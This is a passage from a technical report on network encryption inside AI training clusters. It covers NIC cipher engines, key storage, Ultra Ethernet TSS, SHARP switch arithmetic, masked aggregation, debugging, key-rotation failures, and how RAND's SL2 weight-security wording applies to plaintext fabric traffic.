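| ConnectX-6 Dx, BlueField-2 | Up to 200 Gb/s | IPsec for RoCE, with a possible bandwidth limit | NVIDIA IPsec guide |
| ConnectX-7 | Up to 400 Gb/s | IPsec for RoCE; MACsec at alpha level | NVIDIA IPsec guide and NVIDIA MACsec guide |
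| ConnectX-8, Ethernet | 2 × 400 Gb/s | IPsec, PSP and, in some documents, MACsec | NVIDIA datasheet, September 2025; NVIDIA firmware notes, December 2025 |
| ConnectX-8, InfiniBand | 800 Gb/s | None described | NVIDIA manual |
| ConnectX-9 | 1.6 Tb/s per GPU | IPsec, PSP | NVIDIA platform description |
| Spectrum-4 and Spectrum-6 switches | 800 Gb/s ports | MACsec not mentioned | NVIDIA platform description |
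| Marvell optical module | 1.6 Tb/s | MACsec, for links between data centers | Fibre Systems, 2026 |
| HGX B200 and B300, NVLink | Up to 8 GPUs | Encrypted in confidential computing mode | NVIDIA performance article |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, NVLink | 72 GPUs | Encrypted across the rack | NVIDIA product page; Tech Edition, June 2026 |

### Keys for a thousand peers

A fast cipher engine can still stall if it has to wait for a key. An ordinary encrypted connection between two offices needs one pair of keys, but a NIC in a training cluster may exchange data with hundreds or thousands of other NICs, and it needs the right key for every packet.

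In NVIDIA's IPsec example, two machines use separate keys for the two directions, and each machine stores both. Every key comes with a counter, so that the NIC never reuses a packet's number. The receiver also keeps a replay window, a record of which recent packets have arrived, so that it can reject a copy that an attacker sends again. With 256-bit keys and the 64-packet window from NVIDIA's example, the minimum for one peer is:

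| | Sending | Receiving |
|---|---|---|
| Key | 32 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Salt (a fixed part of each packet's number) | 4 bytes | 4 bytes |
| Key identifier | 4 bytes | 4 bytes |
| Packet counter | 8 bytes | 8 bytes |
| Replay window | none | 8 bytes |
| Total | 48 bytes | 56 bytes |

Each peer therefore takes 104 bytes. Suppose a mixture-of-experts model runs on 1,024 accelerators in 128 servers, with one NIC per accelerator, and any accelerator may send tokens to any other. Each NIC has 1,016 peers in other servers, so it needs 2,032 keys, which take about 106 KB of memory. If every connection had its own keys and the software opened four connections to each peer, the keys would take about 423 KB. In a cluster of 100,000 accelerators where every NIC talked to every other, even one pair of keys per peer would take 10.4 MB per NIC.

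A real NIC needs more, because it also stores addresses and rules for choosing the right key. The keys compete with RDMA connection details for fast on-chip memory. Burstein plots the ConnectX-8's RDMA throughput with up to about 4,000 connection endpoints, roughly the number in the four-connection case, but gives no separate results with encryption on.

When the on-chip memory is full, the NIC has to fetch keys from elsewhere, usually the server's main memory. If a fetch across the PCIe bus takes 1 µs, a 400 Gb/s link could send 12 full-size packets in that time. Fetches would be most frequent in an all-to-all exchange, where successive packets may go to different peers.

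MACsec originally used a 32-bit packet number, so a link needs a new key after 4.3 billion packets. At 400 Gb/s with 4,096-byte payloads, that takes six minutes. NVIDIA's hardware also supports the extended version, whose 64-bit packet number removes this problem.

The replay window can be too small as well. Modern training fabrics spread packets over several paths, so some arrive out of order. At 400 Gb/s, 64 full-size packets pass in about 5 µs. Burstein puts a normal round trip at 5 to 10 µs, so a packet delayed in a congested switch could arrive after the window has moved past it, and the receiver would drop it. A window of 4,096 packets would tolerate longer delays but takes 512 bytes per peer, more than five times as much as everything else in the table.

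This is why older designs can handle RDMA poorly even when their cipher is fast. But the minimum for the 1,024-accelerator cluster is small enough that it shouldn't rule out IPsec on a recent NIC.

### One key for the whole job

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, formed by network and computing companies in 2023, is developing a replacement for RoCE. Version 1.0 of its specification, published in June 2025, includes an encryption layer called the Transport Security Sublayer (TSS), which is optional to enable. Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* describes TSS as a response to IPsec's limitations in networks that need many encrypted connections.

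TSS groups machines into secure domains. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* explains that an operator can create a domain for each job or customer. The NICs in a domain can then share one key instead of using a separate pair of keys for every peer.

If two of the 1,024 NICs sharing a key encrypted different packets with the same number, an eavesdropper could combine the encrypted packets and learn about the data. One solution is for each NIC to derive its own sending key from the shared key and its identifier. The receiver reads the sender's identifier from the packet header and derives the same key, so it doesn't have to store 1,016 keys.

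With this method, a NIC could store the current shared key (32 bytes), the key that will replace it (32 bytes), identifiers for the domain and itself (8 bytes) and its own packet counter (8 bytes). The total is 80 bytes, compared with 106 KB for IPsec, and it doesn't grow as more machines join the job. This estimate leaves out replay protection, on the assumption that the transport protocol already records which packets have arrived. A NIC might also keep recently derived keys to avoid deriving them again for every packet.

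A thief who extracts the shared key from one NIC can decrypt the whole job's traffic. With separate IPsec keys, the thief could read only the traffic to and from that NIC. Operators can limit the damage by changing the shared key often, but the thief can still decrypt any traffic recorded while the stolen key was in use.

TSS runs entirely in the NICs, and switches can forward the packets without supporting TSS. It doesn't work with RoCE, so a NIC that also carries RoCE traffic needs IPsec to encrypt that traffic.

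### Finding a server that can encrypt

A cluster built over several years may contain some NICs that can encrypt and others that can't. Software such as Kubernetes, which decides where to run each job, could place a sensitive job on a server whose NIC can't encrypt. Inavolu and Hasan presented a solution at the Netdev conference in July 2026 that lets a job request MACsec support.

The testbed used OCTEON data processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with their own processors. A program on each server, DRANet-Sec, reports which of the server's network devices support both RDMA and MACsec. When a user requests a device with both, Kubernetes finds a suitable server and attaches the device to the job. The DPU then turns the job's data into RoCE packets, and its MACsec engine encrypts them on their way to the port, without any changes to the application.

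The report is hard to keep accurate because the server sees an RDMA-capable device, but the MACsec engine and the network port are on the DPU. Inavolu and Hasan therefore pass the MACsec engine's state back to the server, where DRANet-Sec can read it. This could help prevent the kind of failure that the BlueField-3 users reported, in which an operator believes traffic is encrypted when it isn't.

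The slides from Inavolu and Hasan show the complete path from a job's request to encrypted packets, using a standard RDMA bandwidth test as the job, but they don't include throughput figures. The DPU also builds its RoCE packets in software and copies the data through a buffer in its own memory, whereas a training NIC builds packets in hardware and reads directly from the GPU. The work demonstrates a way to assign jobs, but an operator can't use it to predict how fast encrypted training would run.

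### How long the hardware reason will last

Among NVIDIA network cards used for RoCE, it is already mainly the older ones that lack a cipher engine. If operators replace network cards after about five years, most plain ConnectX-6 cards will be gone by 2028. ConnectX-7 cards can run IPsec if the operator bought a version that supports it. Replacing network cards is also much cheaper than replacing GPUs, so operators don't have to wait for a new cluster to upgrade them.

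NVIDIA is shipping Vera Rubin systems with ConnectX-9 cards in 2026. After that, operators using RoCE will find it hard to argue that no suitable encryption engine exists. They could still object that nobody has published a test of the ConnectX-9 engine at full speed with thousands of peers.

Ultra Ethernet will take longer to make a difference. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ultra Ethernet Security (UET‑TSS) Tailored For AI And HPC* promotes two Rambus encryption circuit designs that handle TSS at up to 1.6 Tb/s. Rambus sells these designs to chipmakers to build into future NICs, and it doesn't name a NIC that uses them. Operators would also have to move their training traffic from RoCE to the new transport, and Semiconductor Engineering expects the two to coexist for some time.

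New optical modules will mostly help with links between buildings. After its May 2026 meeting, OIF, an industry group that develops common specifications for optical equipment, announced a project on MACsec in 1.6 Tb/s pluggable modules (OIF, 2026). OIF's existing agreements for these modules don't cover encryption, so the project will produce a white paper with a recommended profile. OIF gives city-wide links as an example of where operators need encryption. The modules use coherent optics, which companies use for long distances but which cost too much for most short cables in a data hall.

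A module that encrypts also needs a safe way to receive its keys. OIF has a separate project to secure the management commands between a switch and its modules. IEEE 802 Nendica's *Follow up discussion of Ethernet link security for datacenter interconnection* (2025) considers encrypting inside coherent modules at the physical layer, below Ethernet frames. This would add no bytes to the frames, and an operator could install it by replacing or updating the modules.

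NVIDIA's Spectrum-X Photonics switches save power by placing the optics next to the switch chip instead of in pluggable modules. Operators can't add link encryption to those ports by replacing a module, so the switch itself would have to provide it.

An operator who upgrades to a new 800 Gb/s InfiniBand fabric gets NICs with cipher engines but still has no documented way to use them on InfiniBand packets. That will change only if the InfiniBand standard adds encryption, NVIDIA provides its own method, or the operator moves to Ethernet.

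## Switch arithmetic and debugging that need readable packets

Some operators would hesitate to encrypt InfiniBand even if it had an encrypted packet format, because their switches can add gradients together in transit, which shortens the exchange between accelerators. Engineers also examine network traffic when a training run stalls. Encryption could interfere with both the addition and the debugging if the switches can no longer read the data.

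### How SHARP adds up a gradient

NVIDIA's InfiniBand switches contain circuits that do arithmetic on data passing through them, known as in-network compute. NVIDIA calls the system SHARP (Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol). Hoefler, Khalilov and colleagues (2026), in *In-Network Collective Operations*, explain how such a system carries out an all-reduce. Most of them work for companies that make or run large networks, including Broadcom, AMD and Microsoft.

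Suppose accelerators A and B connect to one leaf switch, C and D connect to another, and a spine switch joins the two. The first gradient entry is 3 on A, 5 on B, 2 on C and 4 on D. All four need the sum, 14.

1. A control program called the aggregation manager picks the switches for the job and arranges them in a tree, with the spine switch at the root.
2. Each accelerator's NIC sends its gradient to its leaf switch.
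3. The first leaf switch adds 3 and 5 and sends 8 to the spine switch. The second adds 2 and 4 and sends 6.
4. The spine switch adds 8 and 6.
5. It sends 14 back to both leaf switches, and each passes a copy to its two accelerators.

The switches do the same for every other entry in the gradient.

SHARP has two access keys of its own. According to NVIDIA, the AM_Key protects the aggregation manager's commands to switches and NICs, and the Job_Key protects the messages these devices send one another to set up a job. Each job gets its own Job_Key, but the whole network shares one AM_Key. NVIDIA's software can replace management keys automatically at regular intervals, but only those that differ from port to port, which excludes the AM_Key. Both keys control who may configure the sums. Like InfiniBand's other keys, they don't encrypt anything, so the gradients stay readable.

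### Half the traffic of a ring

A ring all-reduce among *N* accelerators takes 2 × (*N* − 1) steps. At each step, every accelerator sends one chunk, which is *M*/*N* bytes of an *M*-byte gradient, so its total is

2 × (*N* − 1) × *M*/*N*

This matches the formula from Avesani and colleagues. With SHARP, each accelerator sends its gradient up the tree once and receives the total once, so it sends only *M* bytes. For a 1 GB gradient, the comparison is:

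| Accelerators | Each sends in a ring | Each sends with SHARP | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 GB | 1 GB | none |
| 4 | 1.5 GB | 1 GB | 33% |
| 16 | 1.88 GB | 1 GB | 47% |
| 1,024 | 2.0 GB | 1 GB | 50% |

The row for two accelerators applies to the earlier pipeline layout on a cluster of 128 servers. A trillion-parameter model fills 64 servers in that layout, so the cluster holds just two copies and each all-reduce joins two accelerators. SHARP doesn't reduce the data they send.

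SHARP also replaces the ring's many steps (2,046 for 1,024 accelerators) with one trip up and down the tree. This helps most with small gradients, where latency takes more time than data transfer.

Sharded training uses all-gathers and reduce-scatters instead. In an all-gather, the switches can copy each shard to every server, so a server sends its own shard only once. It still receives all the others, so the operation takes about as long as it would without the switches copying. In a reduce-scatter, each server sends its full gradient but receives only its own slice of the total. The gain comes from running the two operations together, because the all-gather mainly uses the incoming half of the link and the reduce-scatter mainly uses the outgoing half. Hoefler and colleagues estimate a saving of up to a factor of two. NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.27.3* added SHARP support for both operations.

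In the trillion-parameter run with full sharding, the forward pass needs one gather, which takes 5 seconds. The backward pass needs a gather and a reduce-scatter, which take 10 seconds without SHARP but could take about 5 with it. At best, SHARP would cut the transfer time in each step from 15 seconds to 10. A dense model would gain little, because its 23 seconds of computation can already overlap with most of the transfers. The mixture-of-experts model, with only 2.3 seconds of computation, could save almost 5 seconds per step. IPsec would add only 0.13 seconds to the same step, so if encryption forced this operator to give up SHARP, losing the switch arithmetic would slow training far more than the cipher would.

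### Measured gains

NVIDIA reports that SHARP doubled all-reduce bandwidth in its June 2021 entry to MLPerf, an industry benchmark. BERT, a language model that is small by current standards, trained 17% faster. NVIDIA also says that an unnamed large service provider gains 10% to 20% on its own AI workloads.

Lambda, which rents out GPU clusters, measured all-reduce bandwidth with 128 MB messages on 16 to 1,536 GPUs. SHARP raised bandwidth by 45% (on 256 GPUs) to 63% (on 128 GPUs). These are large gains, but smaller than the doubling Lambda advertises in the same announcement. Lambda doesn't report how much faster a full training run became.

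A faster all-reduce speeds up training only if the accelerators would otherwise wait for it. Hoefler and colleagues calculate that in-network compute would cut an all-reduce of about 8 GB from 352 to 151 milliseconds. If accelerators spend 20% of each step waiting for all-reduces, this cut would shorten the whole step by about 11%. That speedup is still worthwhile, since by their estimate the network typically makes up less than 20% of a system's cost.

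Small clusters may gain almost nothing from SHARP. In *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) describe training a 33-billion-parameter model at the technology company Samsung SDS. Moving from 8 GPUs in one server to 16 in two reduced throughput per GPU by about 1%. SHARP could recover at most that loss, so they estimate a gain of less than 1%. They expect it to be more useful on larger clusters, where the delay of a long ring is harder to hide.

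Some traffic gains little at any scale. The all-to-all exchanges in mixture-of-experts models give the switches nothing to add up or copy.

Switches also have difficulty adding low-precision numbers. An 8-bit integer can hold only 256 values, and the sum of many of them can easily fall outside that range. The switches could use 16 bits for the partial sums, but that would double the size of the data and cancel the saving from using 8 bits. *A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network* (2026) describes a similar problem with the version of SHARP in NVIDIA's NVLink switches. Compressed formats store small numbers with a scaling factor, which these switches cannot account for when adding. Popular inference programs therefore keep the data at 16 bits when they use SHARP. Number formats also change faster than companies can design new switches.

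### How many operators would lose something

*Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, describes SHARP as ready for production and in use in many training clusters, but gives no count. InfiniBand switches can have SHARP circuits that no one uses. Lambda's customers have to ask for the feature, install a plugin and adapt their training code. On the Samsung cluster, the aggregation manager gave jobs no SHARP capacity.

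The early versions were also poorly suited to shared clusters. According to NVIDIA, the second generation could handle large gradients for only one job at a time. The third, which arrived with 400 Gb/s InfiniBand, can serve several jobs at once.

Other manufacturers have similar hardware. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (2025) describes circuits that add floating-point numbers in the switches of Slingshot, its supercomputer network. Ordinary Ethernet is further behind. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue in *EPIC* that this is because in-network compute needs matching changes to switches, communication libraries and control software, but different companies make each part and none of them benefits by acting alone.

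Yuan and colleagues, whose consortium includes Alibaba Cloud and Lenovo, propose a common design that works with standard RoCE NICs. The design sped up collective operations by up to 1.59 times and training by up to 1.38 times on a testbed of programmable switches. Hoefler and colleagues still expect adoption to be gradual over the next few years.

Few operators currently have to choose between switch arithmetic and encryption on the training fabric. SHARP is common on InfiniBand, which has no standard way to encrypt packets. Ethernet has several encryption standards, but switch arithmetic for RoCE is mostly experimental, so a RoCE fabric usually has none for IPsec to disrupt. This could change with Ultra Ethernet, which already has end-to-end encryption in TSS. Its working group also plans to standardise in-network compute, according to Hoefler and colleagues, many of whom are members.

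### Why a switch cannot add encrypted gradients

AES-GCM, the usual network cipher, encrypts data by XORing it with a secret keystream, so a switch can't get the correct total by adding encrypted values. In an example with 4-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 15 and then wrap round to 0, A holds 5 and B holds 8, so the total should be 13.

| | A | B | Sum in the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 5 (0101) | 8 (1000) | 13 |
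| Keystream | 1 (0001) | 7 (0111) | |
| Encrypted by XOR | 4 (0100) | 15 (1111) | 19, which wraps to 3 |

The switch sends back 3. A and B know both keystreams, but they still can't work out that the total was 13, because other inputs could have produced the same answer. If A had held 1 and B had held 4, they would have sent 0 and 3, and the switch would also have returned 3, even though the correct total would have been 5.

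The authentication tag is also an obstacle, because neither A's tag nor B's matches the sum. The switch can't calculate a new tag without the key, so the receiving NIC would drop the summed packet.

A RoCE switch would also struggle to find the numbers in packets encrypted with IPsec between NICs. In the design by Yuan and colleagues, the sender first announces which operation is coming and how much data it involves. The switch then reads the RoCE headers to match packets from different accelerators. IPsec encrypts the announcement and those headers along with the gradient.

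### Decrypting in the switch

Link encryption doesn't have this problem, because each switch decrypts every packet anyway. The switch could then add the plaintext gradients and encrypt the total for the next cable.

UALink is an open alternative to NVLink whose first specification covered groups of up to 1,024 accelerators. The UALink Consortium's *Specifications* lists in-network compute as an addition in version 2.0, released in April 2026. In Converge Digest's *Kurtis Bowman, Chairman, UALink Consortium*, Bowman explains that a GPU can send one request to the switch instead of asking every other GPU for data. The switch collects the data, performs the calculation and returns the result.

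According to Synopsys' *Four Ways UALink 2.0 Advances AI Scale Up*, a UALink 2.0 switch doesn't decrypt data that it only has to forward. If the data is part of a collective operation, the switch can decrypt it, do the arithmetic and encrypt the result. The specification therefore includes rules for proving a switch's identity and giving it keys. An operator can have both encryption and switch arithmetic, but has to trust the switches that do the arithmetic.

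That is weaker protection than the first version offered. GIXtools' *UALink releases inaugural GPU interconnect specification* quotes a white paper that describes UALink's encryption as protecting traffic from a physical attacker, including one who has planted a device to read it. The new version still offers that protection on the cables, but a switch that helps compute a sum needs access to the unencrypted data. Converge Digest reports that the first products should arrive in 2027. UALink is a scale-up interconnect, so it doesn't solve the problem for a training fabric, but the same method could work on Ethernet switches.

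NVIDIA's NVLink encryption currently lacks such an arrangement. gentic.news reports that confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs disables NVLink multicast, which lets one GPU send the same data to several others at once, and attributes a 61% performance loss on one large model to this. The figure comes second-hand from a GitHub ticket about a single inference workload, and Asad and Grunseid measured losses of only a few percent on well-tuned inference. Still, it shows that encryption can reduce performance by much more than the cipher alone would when it turns off a function of the switch.

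Hoefler and colleagues discuss another option, doing the arithmetic in the NICs. A NIC could decrypt an incoming chunk, add its own accelerator's numbers, and encrypt the result for the next NIC. The switches would carry only encrypted gradients, so NIC-to-NIC encryption could stay in place. This relieves the accelerators of some work, but a ring of NICs still sends nearly twice as much data as SHARP.

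### Adding numbers under a mask

A switch can add encrypted numbers if the cipher uses ordinary addition instead of XOR. With the same secret numbers as before, 1 and 7, A sends 5 + 1 = 6 and B sends 8 + 7 = 15. The switch adds them to get 21, which wraps to 5. A and B each subtract both secret numbers and get −3, which wraps to the correct total of 13. Encryption that permits arithmetic on encrypted data is called homomorphic.

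With a thousand accelerators, each would have to generate and subtract a thousand masks. *HEAR* (Chrapek, Khalilov and Hoefler, 2023) avoids this by making the masks cancel. A adds its own mask and subtracts B's, so it sends 5 + 1 − 7 = −1, which wraps to 15. B again sends 15. The switch adds them to get 30, which wraps to 14. Only A's mask is left, and subtracting 1 gives 13. With any number of accelerators, each subtracts the next one's mask, so only the first mask is left to remove.

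Chrapek and colleagues tested their software on the processors of Piz Daint, a Swiss supercomputer with 100 Gb/s links. For sums of integers, it generally reached about 80% of the unencrypted throughput. Its peak was 9.5 GB/s per server, compared with 11.1 GB/s without encryption. They also simulated the effect on training with 32-bit floating-point gradients. An image model whose only communication was all-reduce took 31% longer per step. Three other models, including GPT-3, took 3% to 17% longer.

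These overheads might be acceptable on a fabric where SHARP saves more than that. But training normally uses floating-point numbers, for which the method is much weaker. Adding a large random mask to a small floating-point gradient would wipe out the gradient's digits, so *HEAR* multiplies by a mask instead. All the accelerators have to use the same mask for a given entry, or the switch would add numbers on different scales. An eavesdropper could therefore divide A's encrypted entry by B's and learn roughly how the two gradients compare. The switches would also need modified floating-point circuits, and the result loses some precision unless each number takes up extra bits.

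Engineers could convert the gradients to integers, which existing SHARP switches can add. But if 1,024 accelerators use 16-bit integers, the sum can be 1,024 times as large as a single entry. Leaving room for that growth takes 10 of the 16 bits, so each entry gets only 6, which is very coarse for a gradient. 32-bit integers would solve this but double the traffic of 16-bit gradients, cancelling SHARP's saving.

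The masks also do not protect data integrity. If a switch added 1 to the encrypted total, the accelerators would decrypt 14 instead of 13 and could not detect the change. Chrapek and colleagues describe a tag that can still be checked after addition, but it could more than triple the amount of data, and they know of no version for floating-point numbers. Additive masking is therefore not yet a practical replacement for AES-GCM in training.

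For now, the need for switch arithmetic is a good argument against end-to-end encryption on fabrics that use such arithmetic heavily, but not against link encryption.

### What engineers inspect when a run stalls

Debugging raises the same issue, because engineers may want to see the packets that encryption hides. They also have plenty of other evidence. NVIDIA's InfiniBand software collects performance and error counts from every NIC and switch using separate management packets. Communication libraries record which operation each accelerator is performing. The table shows what engineers could still read on a RoCE fabric:

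| Evidence | With MACsec on each link | With IPsec between NICs |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator power use and software logs | Readable | Readable |
| Port counters for traffic, errors and dropped packets | Readable | Readable |
| IP headers (addresses and congestion marks) | Readable in switches | Readable |
| RoCE headers (connection, sequence number, memory address) | Readable in switches | Hidden |
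| Copies of packets that a switch sends to a monitoring port | Readable | Only outer headers, size and timing |
| Payload (gradients, activations or weights) | Readable in switches | Hidden |
| Recordings from a tap on a cable | Mostly hidden | Only outer headers, size and timing |

Link encryption hides little from engineers who can log in to the switches. They have to record traffic there instead of tapping a cable.

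IPsec hides more, but each packet carries an IPsec sequence number in a readable header, which engineers can use in place of the RoCE sequence number. If packet 1,057 appears in a recording from the leaf switch but not in one from the spine switch, they know where it was lost. But IPsec gives every packet a new number, even a repeat, so engineers need the NIC's own records to tell whether a later packet is new or a repeat of the lost one.

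Encrypting RoCE headers can also affect how switches handle traffic. Some switches use the UDP port number to spread traffic between two machines across several paths. IPsec in transport mode encrypts the UDP header, so those switches would need another way to divide the traffic. On InfiniBand, switches check the partition key in each packet's transport header. Any future end-to-end encryption for InfiniBand would have to leave that header readable, or operators would lose the isolation that partitions provide.

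### Finding faults without reading packets

The Samsung team describes in detail a training run that went well for about five hours, then stalled at step 3,850 of 3,857. All 16 GPUs made no progress for three hours, wasting 48 GPU-hours, until a timer in NCCL raised an alarm. The usual utilisation figure didn't reveal the stall, because it read 100% on most of the GPUs throughout.

Power use was a better clue, because it had dropped from around 1,000 watts per GPU to about 190. Kim and colleagues then checked NCCL's flight recorder, a log of recent collective operations. One GPU had started an all-reduce before saving a checkpoint, while the other 15 were still waiting to complete a reduce-scatter. The training text had not divided evenly, so that GPU had run out of data slightly early. The network was working normally, and a recording of its packets would mainly have shown that traffic had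 stopped.

Some faults do start in the network. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) describes ICCL, a library that its developers used in production training clusters for several months. NIC ports failed often enough that the developers gave connections a backup. ICCL also has a monitor that looks for network problems at microsecond scale. Because the library runs on the servers, it can time messages without needing the switches to read encrypted packets.

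Neither account is a survey of network faults, and engineers might still need to record packets to diagnose a subtle bug in a NIC or switch. They could often reproduce such a bug on a few servers with made-up data and encryption turned off. That would also be safer than recording a real run, whose packets may contain the model's weights. Debugging is therefore a modest argument against end-to-end encryption and a very weak one against link encryption.

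SHARP can itself make debugging harder. Computers round floating-point numbers, so the order of addition affects the result. A computer that keeps three digits gets 100 if it adds 0.4 to 100 twice, but 101 if it adds the two 0.4s together first. A job that restarts on different servers may use a different SHARP tree and produce slightly different gradients. Hoefler and colleagues note that fixing this can double the data and computation, which would cancel SHARP's advantage. An engineer who needs to repeat a failed step exactly might prefer to turn SHARP off.

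### Key mismatches and failed key changes

Encryption also introduces new faults. Suppose A's NIC starts using a new key before B's NIC has received it. B's authentication check fails, so B drops the packet. A resends it with the same key, and B drops it again. B can't complete its part of the all-reduce, and soon every accelerator in the job is waiting. The cable and both ports still appear healthy, so engineers need a counter for failed authentication checks to find the cause quickly.

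InfiniBand operators are already familiar with a milder form of this problem through the M_Key. A mismatched M_Key blocks only management packets, so it doesn't immediately stop gradients from crossing the fabric.

There appears to be no public data on how often key changes fail in training clusters. Even a very low failure rate could matter, because a large job uses many keys. The table compares encryption schemes for 1,024 NICs in 128 servers, assuming that one key change in a million fails and that any failure stops the job. The MACsec rows cover only the links between NICs and leaf switches.

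| Scheme | Key installations per day | Average time between stops |
|---|---|---|
| MACsec, 32-bit packet numbers, new key every six minutes | 491,520 | 2 days |
| MACsec, 64-bit packet numbers, new key every day | 2,048 | 16 months |
| IPsec, separate key for each direction between every pair, new key every day | 1,040,384 | 1 day |
| TSS, one shared key, new key every day | 1,024 | 32 months |

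The first row is close to a worst case because the packet numbers run out every six minutes only if the link is always busy. The IPsec row assumes an all-to-all in which every NIC communicates with every NIC in the other servers. A job that uses only rings would need far fewer keys.

Operators can make failures much rarer by changing keys in a safe order. Every receiver gets the new key first and keeps accepting the old one for a while. Senders switch to the new key only when all the receivers are ready. A NIC that misses the update then causes an alert instead of stopping the job. Switches that decrypt data for SHARP-style arithmetic would also have to take part in the key change, which Hoefler and colleagues list among the drawbacks of combining encryption with arithmetic in the switches.

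Support for key rotation also varies between products. In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA lists key rotation as unsupported for confidential computing on a single B200 GPU. UALink 2.0 includes it specifically for long training jobs.

A short trial run would not reveal a faulty key change. With daily key changes, an encrypted job could run for hours without problems and still stop the next day. The test should therefore force several key changes while the accelerators are exchanging data. Kim and colleagues' run stalled on a similarly late fault, which could occur only when a GPU ran out of data at the end. They now run a 2.7-second check before each launch to catch uneven data.

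## What security levels for model weights ask of traffic inside a cluster

An operator that leaves its fabric unencrypted so that switches can do arithmetic on the traffic, or so that engineers can debug it, may also have promised to protect its weights to one of RAND's five security levels. A few lines in the appendix where RAND lists the measures for each level determine whether it can do both. The levels are cumulative, so an operator at SL4 must also implement the measures for SL1 through SL3.

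RAND warns that its lists "do not represent a standard" and that readers should use them only to calibrate security measures against security outcomes. It sets up no compliance process, so operators cannot be certified. Where its measures overlap with a NIST standard for government contractors, it accepts "an equivalent alternative". An operator that does not meet one item on a list might therefore still resist the attackers at that level. But AI companies refer to these levels in their safety policies, so the wording of the lists affects what those policies promise.

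### The encryption lines at SL1 and SL2

At SL1, RAND asks operators to make a best effort to encrypt weights in storage and when they cross an untrusted network, such as the internet. The encryption should be at least 128-bit. Few people would call a fabric inside a guarded hall untrusted, so an operator can leave its traffic unencrypted and still meet SL1.

Two lines in RAND's description of SL2 could apply to a training fabric. The first is "Plaintext weights are not transported over public or unencrypted channels." The second, which covers networks in general, is that communications are encrypted by default. RAND's examples are SSH for remote logins, HTTPS for websites, WPA for Wi-Fi, and the secure versions of two protocols for file sharing and staff directories.

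The first line applies only if weights cross the fabric. They do in the trillion-parameter run with full sharding, but in the pipeline layout with 64 stages they wouldn't until reinforcement learning began. The second line also covers gradients and activations, but "by default" allows exceptions.

### Reading the SL2 line literally

Read literally, the first line rules out carrying weights over a plaintext fabric, because that fabric is an unencrypted channel no matter how good the guards and partitions are.

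The change from SL1 to SL2 supports this reading. RAND limits the SL1 line to untrusted networks and drops that limit at SL2. If the SL2 line still meant only untrusted networks, "unencrypted" would add little to "public". The two words make more sense as separate conditions. A company that sends a weights file over the internet by HTTPS is using an encrypted but public channel, so it must also encrypt the file. On a private network, encrypting the channel is enough.

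At SL2, RAND requires guarded data centers but counts storing weights with a standard cloud provider as meeting that requirement. It makes no such exception for encryption in transit.

Read literally, the requirement leaves the type of encryption fairly open. MACsec would meet it by making every cable an encrypted channel, even though every switch still handles plaintext. RAND raises the minimum for stored weights to 256-bit encryption at SL2 but gives no new figure for traffic.

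RAND does not define what counts as a channel. NVLink and a server's internal bus also carry weights from one chip to another. If these counted as channels, a company training a model across several of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs could not have met SL2 in 2024, because Hopper sends NVLink traffic in plaintext. RAND is unlikely to have intended that for its second-lowest level. The literal reading makes more sense if a channel starts where the NIC puts packets onto a network.

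### Treating a guarded fabric as a trusted channel

The other reading is that RAND wanted to protect weights moving between controlled places, and that a fabric inside a guarded hall is part of one such place. SL2 would then make SL1's best effort a firm requirement, but still only for networks that outsiders might reach.

RAND's examples fit this view, since all of them are protocols for office networks, websites and file servers, and none can encrypt RDMA traffic between accelerators. RAND also distinguishes transporting weights from using them. An all-gather looks like use, because the cluster is fetching part of a model in the middle of a calculation, much as a single computer fetches data from its own memory. RAND doesn't ask for hardware that protects weights in use until SL4.

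The SL2 line on transport still applies at SL4, where RAND also requires operators to keep weights in a "protected setup". RAND says this setup can be a whole data center, in which case the restrictions apply to communications between the data center and the outside world. An operator could argue from this that traffic inside the setup needs no further protection, but RAND ties the passage to its rules on storing weights and on the interfaces to them. The transport rules are in a separate part of the list.

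The US government accepts plaintext classified data inside approved areas, which is a precedent for leaving traffic inside a cluster unencrypted. However, those areas have stricter controls than RAND requires at SL2.

The two readings lead to different results for the same plaintext traffic:

| Plaintext traffic | Literal reading of SL2 | Trusted-channel reading of SL2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight shards inside one guarded hall | Not allowed | Allowed |
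| New weights sent to inference workers in the same hall | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Gradients and activations only | Allowed as an exception to encryption by default | Allowed |
| Weights sent between buildings | Not allowed | Allowed only if the operator controls the whole route |

The literal reading fits RAND's words better, but the trusted-channel reading may be closer to what RAND intended, since its examples suggest that it wasn't thinking about training fabrics when it wrote the line. An operator that relies on the trusted-channel reading should say so when it claims SL2, because most people would take the claim to mean that plaintext weights never cross a network.

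### Internal traffic in the zero-trust model

RAND gives further evidence by tying each level from SL1 to SL4 to a grade in CISA's *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023). CISA is the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. Under zero trust, a system checks each request for access and doesn't trust a machine merely because it is on the internal network. CISA wrote the model for federal agencies and grades them separately on encrypting network traffic and on encrypting data:

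| RAND level | CISA grade | Network traffic | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Traditional | Agency encrypts very little | Agency encrypts very little |
| SL2 | Initial | Agency begins to encrypt all traffic to internal applications | Agency encrypts all data in transit |
| SL3 | Advanced | Agency encrypts all applicable internal and external protocols | Agency encrypts data in transit and in storage "to the maximum extent possible" |
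| SL4 | Optimal | Agency continues to encrypt traffic as appropriate | Agency also encrypts data in use where appropriate |

The Initial grade favours the literal reading of SL2. CISA lists an agency's internal networks among its examples of channels, and it defines data to include fragments of files on networks, which would cover a shard of the weights. It also presents zero trust as a move away from defending a perimeter, whereas the case for a trusted fabric depends on the perimeter around the hall.

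In the data column, CISA expects encryption of all data in transit, which includes shards exchanged between two GPUs. An operator might be able to meet the traffic column without encrypting those exchanges, by arguing that the Initial grade only requires an agency to have begun encrypting internal traffic and that the GPUs are not really using an "internal application".

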